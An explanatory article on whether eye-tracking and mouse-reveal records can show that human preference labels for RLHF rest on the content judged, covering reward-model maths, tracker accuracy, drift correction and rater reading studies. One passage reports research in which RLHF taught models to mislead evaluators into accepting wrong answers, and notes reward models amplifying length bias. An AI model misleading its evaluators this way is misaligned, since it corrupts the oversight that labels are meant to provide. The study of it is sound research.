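# Eye-Tracking as a Check on Whether Human Preference Labels Rest on the Content Being Judged

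## What a preference label leaves out and what an eye tracker records

A preference label records which of two outputs a person judged better. Chatbot developers collect these labels in large numbers by showing raters a prompt and two answers and asking them to mark the better one. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its scores to train the chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

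A preference label is a single yes or no. It doesn't show whether the rater read both answers to the end, understood them, or noticed the one sentence that should have decided the choice. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) says that the reason for a preference is generally unknown, "perhaps even to the assessors themselves". Eye tracking might fill part of that gap by recording where a person looks on a screen and for how long. Psychologists have studied reading this way for more than a century, but its application to preference labels is recent. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) says that little is known about whether the way raters read is related to the label they give.

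### How a choice becomes a score

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs. Every answer gets a score, and the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other. In the notation of *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), with $x$ for the prompt, $y^+$ for the preferred answer, $y^-$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the score:

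$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives one answer 1.5 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose the first answer 73 times in 100. Training adjusts the scores to make the collected labels as probable as possible, by reducing the loss $-\log P$ on each pair. If the rater chose the first answer, the loss is 0.31 and training moves the two scores a little further apart. If the rater chose the second, the loss is 1.31 and training moves the scores in the opposite direction by a larger amount. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both would not change it. Pairwise labels can therefore identify only differences in reward, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*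 (2026) points out.

The formula has no term for how the rater arrived at the choice, so a label from someone who checked every claim moves the scores by the same amount as a label from someone who tossed a coin. The resulting scores approximate what raters chose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes this approximation from the true reward, which nobody observes.

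### Four routes to one label

Here is an invented example with two answers to the prompt "How do I get limescale off my bathroom tiles?"

- Answer A: "White vinegar works well on ceramic tiles. (1) Spray it on undiluted. (2) Leave it for fifteen minutes. (3) Scrub with a soft brush and rinse with plenty of water. Keep it off marble and limestone, because the acid eats into the stone."
- Answer B: "It depends on the tiles, but vinegar usually does the job. Spray it on, wait and scrub. If any scale is left, add some bleach to the vinegar and repeat."

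Mixing bleach and vinegar releases chlorine gas, which is poisonous. The last sentence of B is therefore the decisive span, the part of an output that settles which output is better under the labelling instructions. A rater who reads it and knows the chemistry marks A. A rater who likes longer answers with numbered steps also marks A, without reading either answer to the end. A rater who stops after the opening lines marks A too, because A starts with a plain answer and B starts with "It depends", and a rater who guesses marks A half the time.

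All of these labels are correct, so on this pair it makes no difference which rater the developers hired. If the bleach sentence were in the longer answer with the numbered steps, only the first rater could be relied on to reject it. A and B also differ in length, layout, tone and safety all at once, so one label does not show which difference decided the choice. The reward model needs many pairs to separate these differences, and it can do so only if the raters' choices follow the content in pairs where content and appearance favor different answers.

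### Errors that raters pass over

There is good evidence that preference labels often do not rest on the content being judged. The older evidence, from 2023 and 2024, concerns models that developers have since replaced. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers annotated a sample themselves for comparison. When the models had no instruction about tone, the crowdworkers found factual errors in 4.3% of answers and the researchers in 20.3%. The figures were 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious answers, and 2.2% and 24.6% for authoritative ones. The researchers concede that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased, but a gap of that size is hard to explain by bias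 alone.

Ordinary carelessness doesn't seem to explain this either. In a companion experiment, Hosking and colleagues inserted answers to a different prompt as an attention check, and raters scored these lower than the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. People can evidently read well enough to notice that an answer is off topic and still miss that an on-topic answer is false. Standard attention checks catch only raters who fail to notice off-topic answers.

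In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when training exploits this weakness. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. They accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after RLHF with a reward model that imitated human evaluations, although the model had hardly become more accurate. On programming tasks, where the training reward was a pair of simple tests meant to mimic how people check code, the rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the programs after it (558 seconds against 540), so the time spent on a judgement may not show how good it is.

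Later work supports this, with some qualifications. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people looked for flaws in a model's written reasoning, and a confident tone cut their odds of noticing one by roughly two fifths. Their stated trust and agreement did not change, so a questionnaire would have missed the effect. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) took dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. In the much larger *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues analysed about 12,000 votes on answers from chatbots with web search. They added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model, where a positive coefficient means that answers with more of the feature tend to win. The coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported the claim next to them and 0.273 for irrelevant citations. These two figures are correlational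 and come from some 800 conversations that a language model coded. Still, one would expect a wider gap if most voters had opened the links.

Not all raters behave like this. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers vote on answers to scientific questions, reports a length coefficient of 0.141, less than half of Search Arena's 0.33, and a clear preference for citations that support the claim. When Hou and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of its comparisons, accounting for citations and content, the effect of length was no longer significant, and extra citations slightly lowered an answer's chances of winning. The raters' expertise probably explains the difference, though the two platforms also differ in their questions and instructions.

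Even a slight preference for appearance matters, because training can amplify it. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), always choosing the longer answer matches about 57% of the human labels in two well-known datasets. That is not far above the 50% expected by chance, but RLHF turns a slight bias like this into a strong one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people and reward models on a set of surface features, and found a correlation with preference of +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately reversed a random 10% of labels, which lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop few developers would notice. The model relied more on length as the labels carried less information about content. With 30% reversed, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward had risen from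 0.16 to 0.29.

The same paper gives reason to doubt the explanations raters offer for their choices. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers. On four trials each, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They didn't object in 91% of the 200 cases, and some praised the rejected answer in detail. Explanations given after the fact may therefore have little to do with the choice. An eye tracker records raters while they read, so its data don't depend on their memory or candour.

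### What the eyes do with a sentence

Most eye trackers today film the eye and use the image to estimate where on the screen the person is looking. During reading, the eyes alternate between short pauses, called fixations, and fast jumps, called saccades. Kliegl, Nuthmann and Engbert (2006), in *Tracking the Mind During Reading*, give 150 to 300 milliseconds for a typical fixation and about 30 for a saccade. Readers take in visual information almost entirely during fixations. An average saccade covers seven to nine letters. About 15% of saccades in skilled reading are regressions, which go back to text the eyes have already passed. Many words get no fixation. Readers often skip words that are short, common or easy to predict, and can identify some of them from the corner of the eye.

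Take the decisive sentence from answer B, "If any scale is left, add some bleach to the vinegar and repeat." A careful reader might produce this record (the numbers are invented):

| Fixation | Word | Duration (ms) | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | scale | 210 | skips "If" and "any" |
| 2 | left | 190 | skips "is" |
| 3 | add | 200 | moves to the next word |
| 4 | bleach | 240 | skips "some" |
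| 5 | bleach | 180 | stays on the same word |
| 6 | vinegar | 230 | skips "to" and "the" |
| 7 | bleach | 260 | regression |
| 8 | vinegar | 200 | moves forward again |
| 9 | repeat | 210 | skips "and" |

Reading researchers condense such a record into a few standard measures. For the word "bleach", the first-fixation duration is 240 ms. The gaze duration, which adds up all fixations on a word before the eyes first leave it, is 420 ms. The total reading time, which includes the return visit, is 680 ms. For anything larger than a word, the analyst assigns fixations to a region of the screen, called an area of interest, and computes the dwell time within it. Here, the words from "add" to "vinegar" account for 1,310 of the 1,920 ms, about two thirds.

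Coverage, the share of words on which the gaze rested long enough to count, is only 6 out of 13, or 46%, even though the reader missed nothing. Competent readers skip words, so a check that required a fixation on every word would reject good raters.

### From the eye to the mind

Eye-tracking data would be easy to interpret if the eyes simply followed thought. In 1980 the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed two assumptions that come close to this. The immediacy assumption is that readers try to interpret each word as soon as they meet it, at the risk of sometimes guessing wrong, rather than waiting for later words to clear up an ambiguity. The eye-mind assumption is that the eyes stay on a word for as long as the mind is working on it. If both hold, gaze duration directly measures processing time, so 420 ms on "bleach" would mean 420 ms of thinking about bleach.

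Kliegl and colleagues tested this on 222 people who each read 144 sentences. They estimated how twelve variables influenced every first-pass fixation, including the length, frequency and predictability of the fixated word and of the words before and after it. A hard word lengthened the fixation on the word after it, as if readers were still processing the hard word when their eyes moved on. More surprisingly, fixations were also longer when the upcoming word was easy to predict, which suggests that readers were already retrieving it from memory. The researchers concluded that the mind processes several words in parallel most of the time.

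Some researchers dispute that conclusion. In rival models, attention moves from word to word in strict order, though the eyes may leave a word before the mind has finished with it. Defenders of these models suspect that part of the next word's apparent influence comes from fixations that landed one word too early, or that the tracker placed there by mistake. More broadly, *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* (Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2025) cites the eye-mind hypothesis as an example of a contentious way to turn a concept into a measurement.

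The dispute matters less for preference labels than for research on single words. If some of the time recorded on "bleach" was spent thinking about "vinegar", that is a serious problem for a psycholinguist studying either word, but a small one for checking whether a rater read a six-word span. Such a check still depends on the weaker assumption that people generally think about the passage they are looking at, which also fails at times.

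### What has to hold

Four conditions must hold before we can conclude from a gaze record that a label rests on the content. Each can fail even when the ones before it hold.

1. The gaze was on the decisive span. Trackers make errors, and lines of text sit close together, so a fixation that the software assigns to the bleach sentence may have fallen on the line above.
2. The rater took the span in. Eyes can travel over a sentence while the mind is elsewhere, and a rater can also read every word of the bleach sentence attentively without knowing that the mixture is dangerous.
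3. The span affected the choice. Someone may notice the bleach, understand the danger, and have settled on answer A already because of its numbered steps. Long looking does not settle this. Hooge and colleagues warn that people look longer at what they like and also at what they find difficult. In one example from de Langis and colleagues, who had raters uncover blurred text with a mouse as a stand-in for eye tracking, a rater lingered on the odd claim that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon", and then chose the answer that contained it.
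4. The record can tell such labels from others. Suppose that raters who used the decisive span do look at it longer on average. The check still has to work on single labels, where a slow reader who missed the point may produce the same dwell time as a quick reader who saw it. Low coverage is just as ambiguous: it can come from careless reading, or from a pair in which one answer is so plainly worse that a few lines are enough to decide.

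## From camera signal to a word on the screen

Eye-tracking software converts the camera's images into positions on the screen, the positions into fixations, and the fixations into words that the rater looked at. Each conversion can introduce errors, so the recorded word may not be one the rater looked at.

### Calibration

Most laboratory trackers shine infrared light at the face and use an image of the eye to locate the center of the pupil and the light's reflection on the cornea. How these positions correspond to a point on the screen differs from person to person, so each session begins with a calibration. The rater looks at a series of dots in known places, and the software fits a function that turns the measurements into screen positions. To validate the calibration, the rater looks at known dots again and the software compares its estimates with the true positions. Researchers report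 the error in degrees of visual angle, which is the angle at the eye between the true and estimated directions of gaze. At a distance of 60 cm, one degree covers about 10.5 mm of screen.

Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, calibrated the eye tracker with nine dots and validated the calibration with seven. Participants sat about 60 cm from the screen without a chin rest. The average error was 0.76 degrees, and 83% of validations had an error of one degree or less. This is normal for the equipment. *From zero to lab*, a 2026 guide to setting up a psychology laboratory, gives an error of 0.5 to 1 degree for modern systems.

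These figures describe the error at the moment of validation. Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*, explain why it changes afterwards. Head movements alter the geometry. Changes in pupil size can look like changes in gaze, so a brighter page may shift the recorded position of an eye that hasn't moved. Validation also depends on the rater looking steadily at each dot, and newcomers often need several attempts.

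Eye trackers also work better on some people than on others. Al Madi (2025), in *On the Validity and Benefit of Manual and Automated Drift Correction*, lists glasses, contact lenses, eyelid shape and eyelashes among the causes of error. Blinks alone can cause the loss of up to about 10% of samples, according to Niehorster and colleagues. A gap in a rater's record may therefore have nothing to do with carelessness.

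### From samples to fixations

A tracker records gaze position at a fixed rate. At 60 Hz it takes a sample every 17 milliseconds, or 12 samples in a 200-millisecond fixation but only about two in a 30-millisecond saccade. At 250 Hz the same fixation yields 50 samples and the saccade seven or eight. *From zero to lab* recommends at least 200 Hz for general cognitive research. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) and *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) both used only 60 Hz to record people judging chatbot answers. At this rate the start and the end of a fixation can each be off by up to 17 milliseconds. That hardly matters for the dwell time on a paragraph, but it is a large error when the difference of interest is 20 or 30 milliseconds on one word.

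Software then has to decide which samples belong to a fixation. Salvucci and Goldberg (2000), in *Identifying Fixations and Saccades in Eye-Tracking Protocols*, set out a widely used method, the dispersion-threshold algorithm. It relies on the fact that samples cluster together while the eye rests. For any run of consecutive samples, the dispersion is the horizontal spread plus the vertical spread:

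$$D = [\max(x) - \min(x)] + [\max(y) - \min(y)]$$

The analyst chooses a maximum dispersion, typically 0.5 to 1 degree, and a minimum duration, typically 100 to 200 milliseconds. The algorithm then works through the recording:

1. Take just enough samples to fill the minimum duration and compute $D$.
2. If $D$ is above the maximum, drop the first sample, move along by one and try again.
3. If $D$ is within the maximum, add further samples until the next one would push $D$ over it.
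4. Record a fixation at the average position of these samples, remove them and start again with the next ones.

Suppose the tracker runs at 60 Hz, the minimum duration is 100 milliseconds and the maximum $D$ is 39 pixels, about one degree on the screen that Papadopoulos and colleagues used. The first window holds six samples. If their horizontal positions run from 400 to 412 and their vertical positions from 300 to 309, $D$ is 12 + 9 = 21, which is below the maximum, so the samples form a fixation. A seventh sample with a horizontal position of 418 raises $D$ to 27 and still belongs to the fixation. An eighth at 470 would raise $D$ to 79, so the fixation ends after seven samples, or 117 milliseconds.

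The two settings affect the result. In the invented record of the bleach sentence, the reader fixated "bleach" for 240 milliseconds and then, slightly further along the word, for another 180. In ordinary screen type a letter is about 8 pixels wide, so a shift of two letters is about 16 pixels, and the algorithm would probably merge the two fixations. Gaze duration would stay about the same, but first-fixation duration would rise from 240 to at least 420 milliseconds. Merging fixations on two short words is worse, because the average position may fall between the words or on the one the reader spent less time on. A stricter maximum can instead split a single fixation when the signal is noisy.

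In *The Effect of Fixational Eye Movements on Fixation Identification*, Blignaut and Beelders (2009) found that the best threshold for identifying fixations varied among 31 people because they differed considerably in how still they held their gaze. Hooge and colleagues consider the choice of algorithm fairly unimportant as long as it is sensitive enough, the minimum fixation exceeds 60 milliseconds and the minimum saccade exceeds one degree. But one degree covers nearly five letters of ordinary screen text, so a one-degree minimum would discard many small movements between neighboring words.

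### Eight millimetres on a page of text

The average error of 0.76 degrees is easy to convert into a distance on the screen:

$$600\ \text{mm} \times \tan(0.76^\circ) \approx 8\ \text{mm}$$

A 24.1-inch screen with 1920 by 1200 pixels is about 519 mm wide, so each pixel measures 0.27 mm and the average error is roughly 29 pixels. Ordinary web text, set at 16 pixels with a line height of 1.5, has a line every 24 pixels, so the average error is larger than the distance from one line to the next.

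A fixation lands on the right line only if it falls within 12 pixels of the middle of the line, which is half the line spacing. If the error is equally likely to point in any direction, its vertical part averages about 19 pixels, which is more than this limit. Horizontal errors matter less when the decisive span is several words long. The six words from "add" to "vinegar" take up about 240 pixels, so a horizontal error of 20 or 30 pixels matters only at the two ends. The single word "bleach" is about 48 pixels wide, so a horizontal error of 29 pixels moves a fixation from the middle of the word to outside it.

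None of this affected Papadopoulos and colleagues, who only needed to know whether a person was looking at the left image, the right image or the prompt. Hooge, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6*, cite a recommended minimum of 1 to 1.5 degrees for any area of interest, even with a tracker accurate to half a degree. They also advise a margin around each area at least as wide as the error. A line of ordinary text meets neither condition, because it is 0.6 degrees high and has other lines directly above and below it.

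Reading researchers avoid the problem by enlarging the text. Carr, Pescuma and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithms for the automated correction of vertical drift in eye-tracking data*, tested corrections on data from an experiment in which each letter covered 0.45 degrees. At that size, "bleach" would be 2.7 degrees wide, and if a reader looked at its middle, an error of 0.76 degrees would still place the recorded gaze inside the word.

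### Corrections that cause errors

Larger text doesn't fully solve the problem, because the error grows during reading. The recorded gaze often wanders above or below the line that the person is reading, which researchers call vertical drift. The drift can go in different directions on one screen, so moving the whole record up or down can't correct it. *EMTeC*, a corpus of eye movements on machine-generated texts, describes a reader whose recorded gaze drifted upwards towards the middle of the screen and downwards at the ends of lines near the bottom.

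Carr and colleagues reduced the published remedies to ten algorithms and tested them on 48 readings of Italian children's stories, recorded with a high-grade tracker whose maker claims an accuracy of 0.25 to 0.5 degrees. Two of the researchers also assigned every fixation to a line by hand. The simplest algorithm, *attach*, assigns each fixation to the nearest line, which is the same as making no correction. It matched the hand assignments for 92% of fixations in the median reading. The best, *warp*, finds the closest overall match between the sequence of fixations and the sequence of words on the page, and it reached 97.3%.

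These medians don't show how badly an algorithm can fail on a single reading. An algorithm that groups fixations by height raised the share of correct assignments from 19% to 96% on one reading, but an algorithm that fits sloping lines through the fixations lowered it from 88% to 7% on another. Without a hand-corrected version for comparison, a researcher can't know whether the algorithm has improved the assignments or made them worse.

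Al Madi added distortions to artificial recordings in which the true line of each fixation was known. The algorithms put 67% to 84% of fixations back on the right line. Novices correcting by hand reached 78%, and experts reached 92%. The expert figure is somewhat inflated, because Al Madi classed people as experts partly for scoring above 90%. Hand correction is slow, but *Combining automation and expertise* (Al Madi, Torra and colleagues, 2025) found that a person working with an algorithm was 44% faster and no less accurate.

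Several of the algorithms pose a more specific problem for preference labels because they divide the fixations into exactly as many groups as there are lines of text and give each line one group. This works for a story that someone reads from top to bottom. But if a rater skips the last line of an answer, the algorithm still assigns it fixations that belong to other lines, and the record wrongly shows that the rater read it. *Warp* also depends on line-by-line reading, and Carr and colleagues warn that it can fail when people skip or reread lines. The best corrections for stories are therefore risky for checking whether a rater read everything. *Attach* can leave a line empty, but it has no protection against drift.

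Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used a different rule. If a fixation is closest to a word on another line than the fixation before it, and lies further to the right, they treat the change of line as drift and move the fixation to the closest word on the previous line. The reasoning is that readers normally reach a new line by jumping back to its left edge, so a move to another line and to the right looks like a measurement error. Suppose that the screen shows answer B on three lines:

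- Line 1: It depends on the tiles, but vinegar usually does the job.
- Line 2: Spray it on, wait and scrub. If any scale is left, add
- Line 3: some bleach to the vinegar and repeat.

A skimming rater fixates "Spray" and then jumps down and to the right, to "bleach". The rule moves the second fixation up to line 2, where the closest word is "it". If the software compares the next fixation with this corrected position, it also places a move from "bleach" to "vinegar" on line 2, at "scrub". The software then records another look at the harmless line above, although the rater has read the dangerous words.

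Careful reading can cause the same error. A rater who reaches "bleach" may look back at "add", at the end of line 2, to check the instruction. This movement is also to the right and to another line, so the rule assigns the fixation to "repeat", the last word of line 3. We would hope to see this kind of rereading around a decisive span. The rule may still correct more errors than it causes, but raters who skim and compare will break its assumption more often than people reading a story.

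Before each answer, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also had participants look at a cross, and used the distance between the cross and the recorded gaze to shift the fixations that followed. They kept the shift only if it brought the fixations closer to words on average. This catches many errors, but it can miss a record that is off by exactly one line, because such a record fits the text about as well as a correct one except at the top and bottom of the text.

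Some evidence supports the suspicion that misplaced fixations explain part of the results of Kliegl and colleagues. *Advancing Dynamic-Time Warp Techniques for Correcting Eye Tracking Data* cites a study in which the reading researchers Erik Reichle and Denis Drieghe showed that such errors can make the next word appear to have an influence it doesn't have.

### Words read without a fixation

Even a perfect record would not list every word that a rater read. Vision is sharpest in the fovea, the central part of the retina, which covers about two degrees, or about ten letters of ordinary screen text. The surrounding region, the parafovea, gives a blurrier view. Readers of English use it to start reading the next word before their eyes get there. Researchers call this parafoveal preview.

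Readers pick up some of a word before they look at it. The classic evidence comes from a technique that the psychologist Keith Rayner introduced in 1975. A computer shows a sentence with one word replaced by a different string of letters. When the reader's eyes cross an invisible boundary just before that position, the computer swaps in the correct word. The swap happens during a saccade, so people rarely notice it. Readers typically spend a few hundredths of a second less on the word if the correct letters were there all along.

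Readers often identify a word from the preview alone, and their eyes skip it. This can happen even with a word that reverses the meaning of a sentence. If the decisive span were "do not add bleach", a rater could take in "not" without fixating it.

Readers can preview only text close to where they are looking. In their guide to areas of interest, Hooge and colleagues describe crowding, an effect that makes objects that are easy to recognise on their own hard to recognise among similar neighbors. It grows stronger the closer the neighbors are and the further the object is from the point of gaze. Printed text consists of small, similar shapes packed tightly together, so a reader can't normally make out a sentence several lines away. If an accurate record shows that the gaze never came near the decisive span, it is safe to conclude that the rater didn't read it. A fixation on the span is weaker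 evidence that the rater did read it because, as Hooge and colleagues also point out, a tracker shows where people looked, not what they saw.

### Webcams and mouse-reveal displays

Most raters work at home, without a laboratory tracker. One alternative is their computer's webcam. WebGazer, a free program that runs in the browser, learns to predict gaze from images of the eyes and calibrates itself on the assumption that people look where they click. Published tests have typically found average errors of around 4 degrees. On the example screen, that is 42 mm or 155 pixels, more than six lines of ordinary text. Some newer webcam systems have achieved errors below 2 degrees in good conditions, but 2 degrees is still about three lines. Many webcams take only 30 images a second, which gives six samples in a 200-millisecond fixation.

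In 2022, Stephen Hutt and Sidney D'Mello derived general features of eye movement from webcam images without working out where on the screen the person was looking, so they needed no calibration. These features correlated moderately with those from a conventional tracker. They may help show how engaged a reader is, but can't show whether the reader looked at the sentence about bleach.

A mouse-reveal display, the kind that de Langis and colleagues used, needs no camera. The text is blurred except in a small area around the pointer, so people read by moving the pointer along the lines. The computer records the pointer's exact position, so there is no calibration error or drift. In 2024, Ethan Wilcox and colleagues presented such a system, Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR), and found that the time the pointer spends on words correlates with reading times from eye trackers. This supports using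 MoTR to study which words are hard to read, but averages over many readers can agree well with eye-tracking data even when one person's record is misleading.

The method also changes the reading it measures. A hand moves more slowly than an eye, so looking back at an earlier sentence takes more effort and people may do it less. The blur removes most of the preview of upcoming words, which makes them harder to skip. A rater might read more thoroughly than usual because the display forces them to go word by word, or give up sooner because it is tiring. The eyes can also move within the clear area, or leave the screen, while the pointer stays put. Blurred text still shows an answer's length and whether it has numbered steps, so a rater who judges by appearance can choose without uncovering much.

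### What each kind of equipment can support

Eye trackers vary widely in accuracy. *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries*, a 2021 review, reports errors below 0.3 degrees for the best trackers and about 0.3 to 1 degree for the middle range. The table uses the geometry of the example screen, with two answers side by side, to give the smallest unit for which each kind of tracker's record would usually be reliable.

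| Equipment | Typical error | Error on the screen | Lines 24 pixels apart | Lines 64 pixels apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best laboratory trackers | 0.3° or less | up to 12 pixels | Line, after checking for drift | Word, if the letters are large |
| Mid-range trackers | 0.5° to 1° | 19 to 39 pixels | Paragraph of several lines | Line, after checking for drift |
| Webcams | 2° to 4° | 77 to 155 pixels | Whole answer | Whole answer, perhaps a long paragraph |
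| Mouse-reveal displays | None for the pointer | None for the pointer | Uncovered words, in altered reading | Uncovered words, in altered reading |

Whoever collects the labels can choose the layout, and widening the line spacing is cheaper than buying a better tracker. But a screen 1,200 pixels high holds 50 lines at 24-pixel spacing and only 18 at 64-pixel spacing. Longer answers then need scrolling or several pages, and the software has to track where each word is at every moment. Both datasets of raters reading chatbot answers used texts that fit on one screen. The answers averaged 58 words in Lopez-Cardona and colleagues' dataset and 65 in He and colleagues' dataset, far shorter than many chatbot answers today.

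## What raters read and what they skip

The largest record of how people read before giving a preference label comes from a mouse-reveal display. De Langis and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of answers from a dataset Anthropic released in 2022 and had three people per pair judge which answer was more helpful. They recruited 300 native English speakers with approval ratings of at least 95% through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Each participant completed a tutorial and judged ten pairs for a flat $3. The instructions were to read the conversation and both answers carefully.

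The preferred answers averaged 142 words, the rejected ones 130 and the prompts 84. The answers were about twice as long as those in the eye-tracking datasets, even though the researchers left out the longest tenth of the items. A word counted towards coverage if the pointer rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds, which excludes words the pointer only crossed.

### Unfinished answers

On average, participants covered 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of the words in the prompts. These figures alone aren't alarming, since the careful reader of the bleach sentence fixated only 46% of its words. But very different ways of reading can produce the same figure. A rater who rests the pointer on 80% of the words while reading will cover 55% of an answer if they stop just over two thirds of the way through, while a rater who reads more lightly can cover 55% and still read to the end.

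The positions of the skipped words suggest that many participants stopped reading early. They rarely skipped words near the start of an answer and skipped more towards the end, especially in the answers they rejected. De Langis and colleagues report an average of 21.71 skipped words in rejected answers and 15.63 in chosen ones. They don't define skipping, but they must have counted only some of the words below the threshold, because at 55% coverage an answer of 136 words has about 61 of those. The difference between rejected and chosen answers is statistically solid, and length doesn't explain it, because the rejected answers were slightly shorter. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, who used a conventional eye tracker, also found that people read preferred and rejected answers differently.

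De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters often recognise the weaker answer early and then stop reading it. But an answer whose best part comes last may also lose because the rater never got that far. The data can't separate these explanations, since the rater's choice is what makes an answer "rejected". Some of the skipping probably happens because chatbot answers often end with stock phrases. The mayonnaise answer, for example, ends with a hope that it helps and an offer of more recipes. Readers can safely skip an ending like that, but not every ending, since the bleach sentence also came last in its answer.

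The flat payment gave participants a reason to finish quickly, and the slow display may have made them more impatient. Of the 68 people who answered a survey after a pilot study, seven complained about the mouse, mainly because it slowed their reading, while eight others liked it, some because they felt more focused. The 55% is therefore a poor estimate of how much raters would cover on an ordinary screen. It also excludes the 1.9% of trials in which participants covered less than a tenth of the words.

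### When stopping early is sound

A rater can safely stop reading when nothing in the rest of the text could change the choice. Here are two invented cases:

- **A sound early stop.** The prompt asks for a vegetarian chili for six people. One answer gives a reasonable recipe with beans. The other begins "Brown 700 grams of ground beef." The rater reads the bean recipe to the end, stops at the beef and chooses the beans.
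- **A missed decisive span.** The prompt asks about limescale again, but this time the advice to add bleach to the vinegar comes at the end of the long answer with the numbered steps. The rater reads the short answer, which is now harmless, and then the first lines of the long one. It looks more thorough, so the rater chooses it.

If all the answers are equally long, and each rater covers 60% of the words in one answer and 10% in the other, coverage is 35% in both records, even if one rater's label is well-founded and the other's favors an answer that recommends poisonous gas.

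The two records differ in which answer the rater left unfinished. In the chili case, the rater left the rejected answer unfinished, and the unread text could reverse the choice only by making up for the beef. In the limescale case, the rater left the chosen answer unfinished, and a single serious error in the unread text would be enough to make the label wrong. Coverage of the end of the chosen answer is therefore likely to be more informative than coverage of the whole pair. The participants usually left more of the rejected answer unread, which is safer than skipping the chosen answer when the decisive span is an error. It is less safe when the decisive span is a strength, as in a solution that starts clumsily and ends with the only correct result.

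When raters miss the ends of answers, they may also do more harm than the number of missed endings suggests. Wu found that randomly reversing a tenth of the labels hardly lowered a reward model's accuracy, but raters who stop reading early don't make random mistakes. They tend to favour answers that begin well, and training on many such labels would do little to teach a reward model to penalise late errors. De Langis and colleagues suggest that designers of labelling tasks could add comprehension questions about the later parts of the answers.

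Some experimental evidence suggests that selective reading can be sound. Tomanek, Hahn and colleagues recorded annotators' eye movements for *A Cognitive Cost Model of Annotations Based on Eye-Tracking Data* (2010), fifteen years before De Langis and colleagues produced what they believed was the first study of how annotators read. Tomanek's team showed 20 students a highlighted phrase from a newspaper article about a plane crash. The students had to mark each word of the phrase as part of the name of a person, a place or an organisation, or as none of these. Ten students saw the whole article and ten saw only the sentence containing the phrase.

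Over 80 examples, both groups made an average of 30.8 errors on the 174 words that might have been names, and took about the same time, 9.2 seconds per example with the article and 8.6 without it. The eye-tracking data help explain why the article made so little difference. In a typical example, only 35% of the students who had the article looked at the text above the sentence, and 16% at the text below. About 14 of their 18 fixations fell on the sentence. They looked at the surrounding text more when the phrase contained rare words, with about five fixations there instead of one. For instance, the phrase "Roselawn accident" doesn't show whether Roselawn is a person or a place, and some students went back up the article to find out.

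Tomanek and colleagues withheld the text that most annotators ignored, which let them check whether ignoring it made the labels worse, something a gaze record alone can't show. On average, the labels were no worse without the text. But with ten people in each group and individual error totals ranging from 21 to 46, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

A more important difference is that the students knew which phrase they had to label and could tell when they needed help with it, whereas someone comparing two chatbot answers doesn't know where the decisive passage is, or whether there is one. For example, a rater who has read half of an answer about limescale has no reason to check the rest for a mention of bleach.

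### Re-reading and agreement

De Langis and colleagues also measured how often participants re-read the prompt or either answer. They counted a section as re-read if a participant left it and came back, ignoring visits of less than a second. Participants re-read at least one section in 54% of trials. They re-read the answer they chose in 38.4% of cases, the rejected answer in 25.4% and the prompt in 26.1%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% went back to the chosen answer last.

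The researchers interpret this last visit as a final check. But if raters also used the mouse to choose, some of these visits may just be the pointer resting on an answer while the rater got ready to click.

To find out whether any of this was related to the quality of the labels, the researchers compared raters who agreed about a pair of answers with raters who disagreed. Re-reading was significantly more common among raters who agreed. Looping, which means going back and forth between the two answers, occurred in about 18% of trials and was significantly more common among raters who disagreed. The other measures gave these results:

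| Measure | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves between sections | 2.42 | 2.56 | 0.001 |
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms | 0.006 |
| Coverage | 58% | 57% | 0.683 |
| Overlap in the words they focused on | 16% | 13% | 0.021 |

Re-reading went with agreement and looping with disagreement, even though a looping rater is also re-reading. This is probably because a single return often confirms a choice the rater has nearly made, while repeated switching is a sign of a close decision, which produces disagreement however carefully people read. A rater who loops may therefore be a careful person with a difficult pair. Re-reading was no more common when the two answers were similar in meaning, but similarity is a poor measure of difficulty, because a single sentence, such as one about bleach, can make it easy to choose between two nearly identical answers.

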